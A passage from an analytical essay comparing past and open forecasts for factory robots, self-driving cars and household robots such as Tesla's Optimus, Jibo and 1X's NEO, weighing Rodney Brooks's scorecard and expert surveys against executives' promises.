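Tesla later took over the Fremont plant and tried to build the Model 3 there with very few people. In April 2018 Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake," and the plant reached 5,000 cars a week in the middle of that year, after Tesla had taken out some of the robots. One robot kept failing to pick up soft fibreglass mats and lay them on battery packs, until Tesla found that the cars didn't need the mats. Handling a soft material was too hard for the robot even in a factory, where every mat was the same. This fits the view that contact with objects is a large part of the problem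 wherever a robot works.

The number of ordinary factory robots in use grew about as much as the International Federation of Robotics had forecast. Its 2017 forecast for 2020 was off by about 1%, despite the pandemic. Deloitte later predicted that the number would pass 5 million in 2025, which it did, and could reach 5.5 million in 2026. If it grew 9% again, as it did in 2025, it would reach about 5.45 million.

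The federation represents robot makers, so it has almost as much reason to be hopeful as Musk does. Its forecasts were better mainly because factories had been buying robots for decades, so past sales were a good guide to future ones. Household robots with arms have no sales history to base forecasts on.

### On the roads, the sceptics were wrong too

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews 20 forecasts about self-driving cars by senior executives, which Brooks had collected by 2017. Of the 18 that had come due by the end of 2025, none had come true, even late. Brooks chose the forecasts himself and scores them strictly. He doesn't count a car as fully self-driving if it relies on remote staff for advice, as Waymo's cars do.

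Musk renewed his promise almost every year. He promised the coast-to-coast drive, then the million robotaxis, and in July 2020 he said he was confident that Tesla would finish the basic functions of a car that can drive anywhere by the end of that year. In 2025 he named six more cities for Tesla's robotaxis, but Brooks found that the service wasn't running in any of them at the end of the year. In October Musk spoke of 500 cars in Austin, but by November he was talking of doubling a fleet there of about 30.

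Other carmakers named similar dates, and Corso notes that self-driving cars were supposed to be available in 2020. Even Waymo, the most successful company in the field, missed badly when it predicted rapid growth. It said in 2018 that it would have enough Jaguars for a million trips a day within about two years of starting production. In late 2026 it provides half a million rides a week, about 7% of that rate.

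By 2022 many people had concluded that driverless cars weren't coming. That October, Bloomberg ran an article headlined "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". Ford closed Argo AI, a self-driving company it had backed, and Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off. He may still prove right about profit, but Waymo was giving about 10,000 rides a week by spring 2023 and has since increased that about 50-fold.

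Brooks made the most instructive error when he predicted in January 2018 that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Seven years later he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. From a passenger's point of view his forecast was wrong, but he doesn't accept that he was wrong, because remote staff can help the cars and the cars don't always stop where the passenger wants.

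By 2022, driverless taxis had repeatedly missed their promised dates, but the service began to grow quickly soon afterward. Repeated missed dates are good evidence that the people promising them are unreliable, but much weaker evidence about how far away the technology is.

### Household robots before the current wave

People have promised robots for housework since at least the 1960s, when a BBC film predicted they would iron and hang up clothes, according to Corso. In 2007, Bill Gates's Scientific American article "A Robot in Every Home" compared robotics with the personal computer industry of the mid-1970s. Gates gave no date of his own but cited South Korea's target for 2013 and the Japan Robot Association's forecast for 2025.

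South Korea came nowhere near putting a robot in every home. The Japanese forecast was a little closer. The industry grew by selling vacuums rather than general helpers, and cleaning and lawn-mowing robots are now a $10 billion market. That is a fifth of the forecast, though the association that made it may have counted other kinds of robot too.

Jibo was a talking tabletop robot with no arms. Its maker took orders in 2014, shipped the robot in 2017 for about $900, and ran out of money the next year. Jibo more or less worked, but it failed because it wasn't useful enough. Amazon's Echo speaker could do many of the same things for a fraction of the price.

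Two laundry-folding machines failed as products even though they worked in a controlled space inside a box, with no children or furniture in the way. Seven Dreamers, a Japanese company, showed the wardrobe-sized Laundroid in 2015 and later priced it at about $16,000. It took several minutes to fold a T-shirt and never reached ordinary customers. FoldiMate, whose cheaper machine needed a person to clip each garment in place, closed in 2021 without selling it to households either.

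The current wave of promises dates from about 2025. In February 2025, Figure's founder said the company would begin early tests in homes within months. Figure's best-documented home test took place in rented homes in September 2026, so it is hard to tell whether the company kept that promise. In March 2025, 1X's chief executive said its NEO robot would be in at least a few hundred homes by the end of the year. In spring 2026, the company was still sending new robots to its own staff first.

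### Optimus stays about a year away

Musk announced Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, in 2021 with a dancer in a robot costume, and said he would show a prototype the next year. He showed a walking prototype in 2022, but getting the robot to do useful work has taken much longer.

In April 2024 Musk said Tesla's Optimus robots would be working in its factories by the end of the year, but by July he had moved the start to 2025 (Morris, 2024). In January 2025 he said Tesla would build 10,000 of them that year, according to Electrek. In January 2026 he admitted that none was doing useful work in a factory, according to *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (尝鲜派, 2026).

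The date for outside customers has moved too.

| When Musk spoke | When other companies would get Optimus |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | From 2025 |
| July 2024 | "Hopefully" in 2026, in high volume |
| April 2026 | Useful outside Tesla "sometime next year" |
| October 2026 | Around the end of 2027 |

The April 2026 date comes from TechRepublic's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale* (2026), and the October date from Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026). If "from 2025" meant the middle of that year, the first customer deliveries were 14 months away in April 2024 and still 14 months away in October 2026, because the schedule had slipped by 30 months in that time.

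The reasons Musk gave in October suggest that the delay isn't only in manufacturing. According to Lambert, he said Tesla still had to solve the AI, the electromechanical design and the robot's reliability, including keeping it from wearing out after a month. A Tesla engineer called the hand one of the hardest parts. Musk agreed, saying the fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but still withstand constant wear. Tesla also has no fleet of robots gathering data as its cars do, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy.

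Musk repeated at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December that he expects useful robots at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) adds that Tesla is already building robots on a line meant to produce a million a year.

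All of these dates are for industrial jobs, so Optimus's delays are poor evidence that homes are the obstacle. The robots were late even though Tesla owns the factories where they were supposed to start, can arrange the work to suit them and has staff on hand to help.

### Brooks's scorecard favours caution

Brooks has published his forecasts with dates and reviewed them every January since 2018, which almost nobody else in robotics has done. He thinks they held up well but that he was, overall, "a little too optimistic". For example, people called him a pessimist when he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, but their share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

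Most of his forecasts have the form "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast fails only if the thing arrives early. If it never arrives, the forecast still counts as right, so someone who wrote "no earlier than 2040" against every invention would rarely lose a point. Brooks's record is good evidence that the executives of 2018 were too hopeful, because if they had been right, he would have been wrong. It is much weaker evidence about when things will arrive. (A few of his forecasts can fail in both directions. He expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040.)

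His most relevant forecast concerns a robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. As of January 2026, he had seen no demonstration. He wrote that Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum find their way around well, but neither can manage a single step.

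Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the position had not changed by August. He complained that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people, and he now thinks his dates for a product may be too early. Figure's test in rented homes a month later partly addresses this complaint, but it covered only three chores, which is different from getting around a whole house.

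Brooks also settled two related forecasts early, because he saw no real progress towards either. He is sure that no robot in service before 2028 will be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and using the toilet, or to carry a parcel from a van to just inside the front door. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots that need no remote staff, so he has a commercial interest, but he made these forecasts before the company existed.

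### What experts without a product expected

A Stanford study panel made one of the better forecasts about home robots in *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). The panel noted that cheap, safe robot arms had recently reached hundreds of laboratories, and expected the resulting research to be applicable in the home "perhaps around 2025". In April 2025, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to it. The panel also expected robots to share data from many homes through the cloud, as they now do in fleet learning. However, its 2025 forecast was about research, and a method that can be applied in the home still needs much more work to become a product.

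Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed forecast for housework in *The future(s) of unpaid work*. They asked 65 AI experts in the UK and Japan how much of the time people spend on each of 17 domestic tasks could be automated within five and ten years. The experts answered between September 2020 and June 2021, and all but eight changed their answers after reading each other's anonymous estimates and reasons.

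| Task | Automatable within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Washing dishes | 33% | 47% |
| Cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 27% | 39% |

The five-year forecast period had ended by the middle of 2026. Lehdonvirta and colleagues had asked what would be technically possible with any kind of AI, whether or not families would use it, so software that orders groceries counts. The forecast of 31% for ironing and folding is arguable by that standard, since robots in laboratories can fold basic laundry, but it was clearly too high as a forecast of what families can buy. The average gives every task equal weight, although people spend far more time on cooking than on mending clothes.

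The answers depended partly on who gave them. Over ten years, the British experts expected 42% on average and the Japanese 36%. British men were the most hopeful, at 46%, against 38% for British women. In Japan it was the other way round, with 35% for men and 38% for women. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Japanese men in such jobs often do little housework and so see little demand for automating it. That is plausible, but the groups were small, and individual experts differed much more, with average forecasts from 9% to 72%. (The paper also says that the British ten-year estimates were 33% higher than the Japanese ones. The averages give 17%, and the 33% fits the five-year estimates.)

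Experts in corporate laboratories and start-ups expected 35%, compared with 40% for academics and 42% for people on the business side. So working on the technology doesn't seem to make people overrate it. These experts answered anonymously and had no customers or investors to impress.

Surveys of AI researchers include only one household skill, folding laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The 352 respondents to the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), expected 20 of its 32 milestones to be reached within ten years. In a 2019 survey, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the median respondent gave laundry folding a 55% chance of being achieved within ten years and 92% within twenty. Only 16 people answered that version of the question, and the middle half of their ten-year answers ranged from 27% to 90%.

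*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) had a much better sample, with 2,778 researchers in all and about 250 estimates for each task. In late 2023, the researchers gave laundry folding at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The estimates for laundry folding had hardly changed from the year before, although ChatGPT had appeared in between and many other forecast dates had moved earlier.

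The laundry forecasts are still unresolved. Sunday Robotics' robot folded 99.1% of garments successfully, which may be close to a shop assistant's standard, but robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. A laboratory demonstration at any price would be enough to meet the standard, so meeting it wouldn't mean that many homes had a folding robot.

The same researchers were far too cautious about mathematics. They gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow, within three years. Researchers can therefore be far too cautious even when they have nothing to sell, and some forecasts about robots may also be too cautious. But mathematics,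 unlike housework, doesn't require handling physical objects.

### Have home forecasts missed by more?

One way to compare forecasts for household robots, factory robots and self-driving cars is to divide the time each development took by the time forecast for it. A factor of 2 means the development took twice as long as forecast.

| Forecast | Time allowed | Time taken | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
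| 5,000 Model 3 cars a week | 5 months | 11 months | 2.2 |
| Self-driving cars for ordinary people (Brin) | 5 years | 8 years | 1.6 |
| A million Waymo trips a day | 4 years | Over 8 years so far | Over 2 |
| Driverless taxis in part of a city (Brooks) | At least 14 years | 6.5 years | Under 0.5 |
| Jibo | 17 months | 38 months | 2.2 |
| A robot in every South Korean home | 7 years | 20 years so far | Over 2.8 |
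| Optimus for other companies | 14 months | 44 months, if Tesla keeps to its latest date | 3.1 |

Jibo was late by the same factor as Tesla's car line, so home products aren't always later than industrial ones. But the older promises of robots that would do housework have never come true, though South Korea's date passed 13 years ago and Laundroid's nine years ago. For every self-driving car forecast, something close to what was predicted appeared with less delay. Brin's cars were three years late, and by the time Ford's date had passed, its customers could ride in another company's driverless taxi.

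Funding and methods may explain those failed forecasts better than the difficulty of working in homes does. Investors put roughly $100 billion into self-driving cars and far less into Jibo and Laundroid, which also predated the large pretrained models that today's home robots use. Home robots could therefore have fallen behind self-driving cars even if homes were no harder to work in than roads.

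It is too early to judge the newer forecasts for home robots, because companies began promising humanoids in homes in about 2025. The record for driverless taxis looked just as bad in 2018, when almost every forecast date had slipped or was about to, and nobody could yet ride in one without a safety driver. The home forecasts that have already come due, from 1X and Figure, were for early tests, and it is common for a new machine to miss a test date by a year.

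Whether the forecaster had a stake seems to matter at least as much as the setting. Of the four forecasts by people without a stake, two were about right, one was probably too hopeful and one was much too cautious. Nearly all the misses by people with a stake were too hopeful. Not everyone selling robots is hopeful, though. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs the home-robot company Weave, told an industry meeting in late 2025 that humanoids were "not yet well defined products", according to Brooks.

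### Forecasts that are still open

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X | First NEOs reach private customers in the US | End of 2026 | No published count |
| Waymo | A million paid rides a week | End of 2026 | Over half a million |
| 1X | Production of 100,000 robots | 2027 | Planning a second factory |
| Tesla | Optimus delivered to other companies | Around the end of 2027 | Early production |
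| Sergey Levine | Even odds that robots can run a household by themselves | 2030 | Some chores, with frequent failures |
| Head of a humanoid company | Humanoids in 10% of US households | 2030 | Almost none |
| Surveyed AI researchers | At least even odds of folding laundry at a shop assistant's speed | 2033 | Good quality, too slow |
| Brooks | No affordable robot that gets around almost any US home | Before 2035 | No laboratory demonstration |
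| Brooks | Robot hands in use still "pathetic" beside human ones | Beyond 2036 | True so far |

The 10% forecast, which Brooks quotes as an example of hype, is the least plausible. It would require about 13 million robots, nearly 1,900 times the number of full-size humanoids sold worldwide in 2025. Even if 1X made 100,000 robots a year from 2027 and sold them all to American families, it would supply only about 3% of the 13 million by the end of 2030.

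Levine's estimate, which he gave Patel in September 2025, is more careful because five years is his median, leaving an even chance that the robots will come later. If they took two or three times as long as he estimated, like most of the promises above, household robots would be able to run a home between 2035 and 2040. This correction is rough, because the factors come from a few famous cases and Brooks's taxi forecast was wrong in the other direction.

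Levine and Brooks also disagree less about dates than their reputations suggest. Levine forecasts what robots will be able to do, whereas Brooks is concerned with the products people can buy, and he allows for an expensive one from 2030. An expensive robot that could run one household in 2030 would fit both forecasts. They disagree more about robot hands, because Levine's household robot would presumably need better ones than Brooks expects to be on sale before 2036.

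The first home forecast to come due is from 1X, which plans to deliver the first NEOs to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online. Delivering a single robot to a paying customer would almost meet that forecast, even if an operator still had to control the robot to fold laundry.
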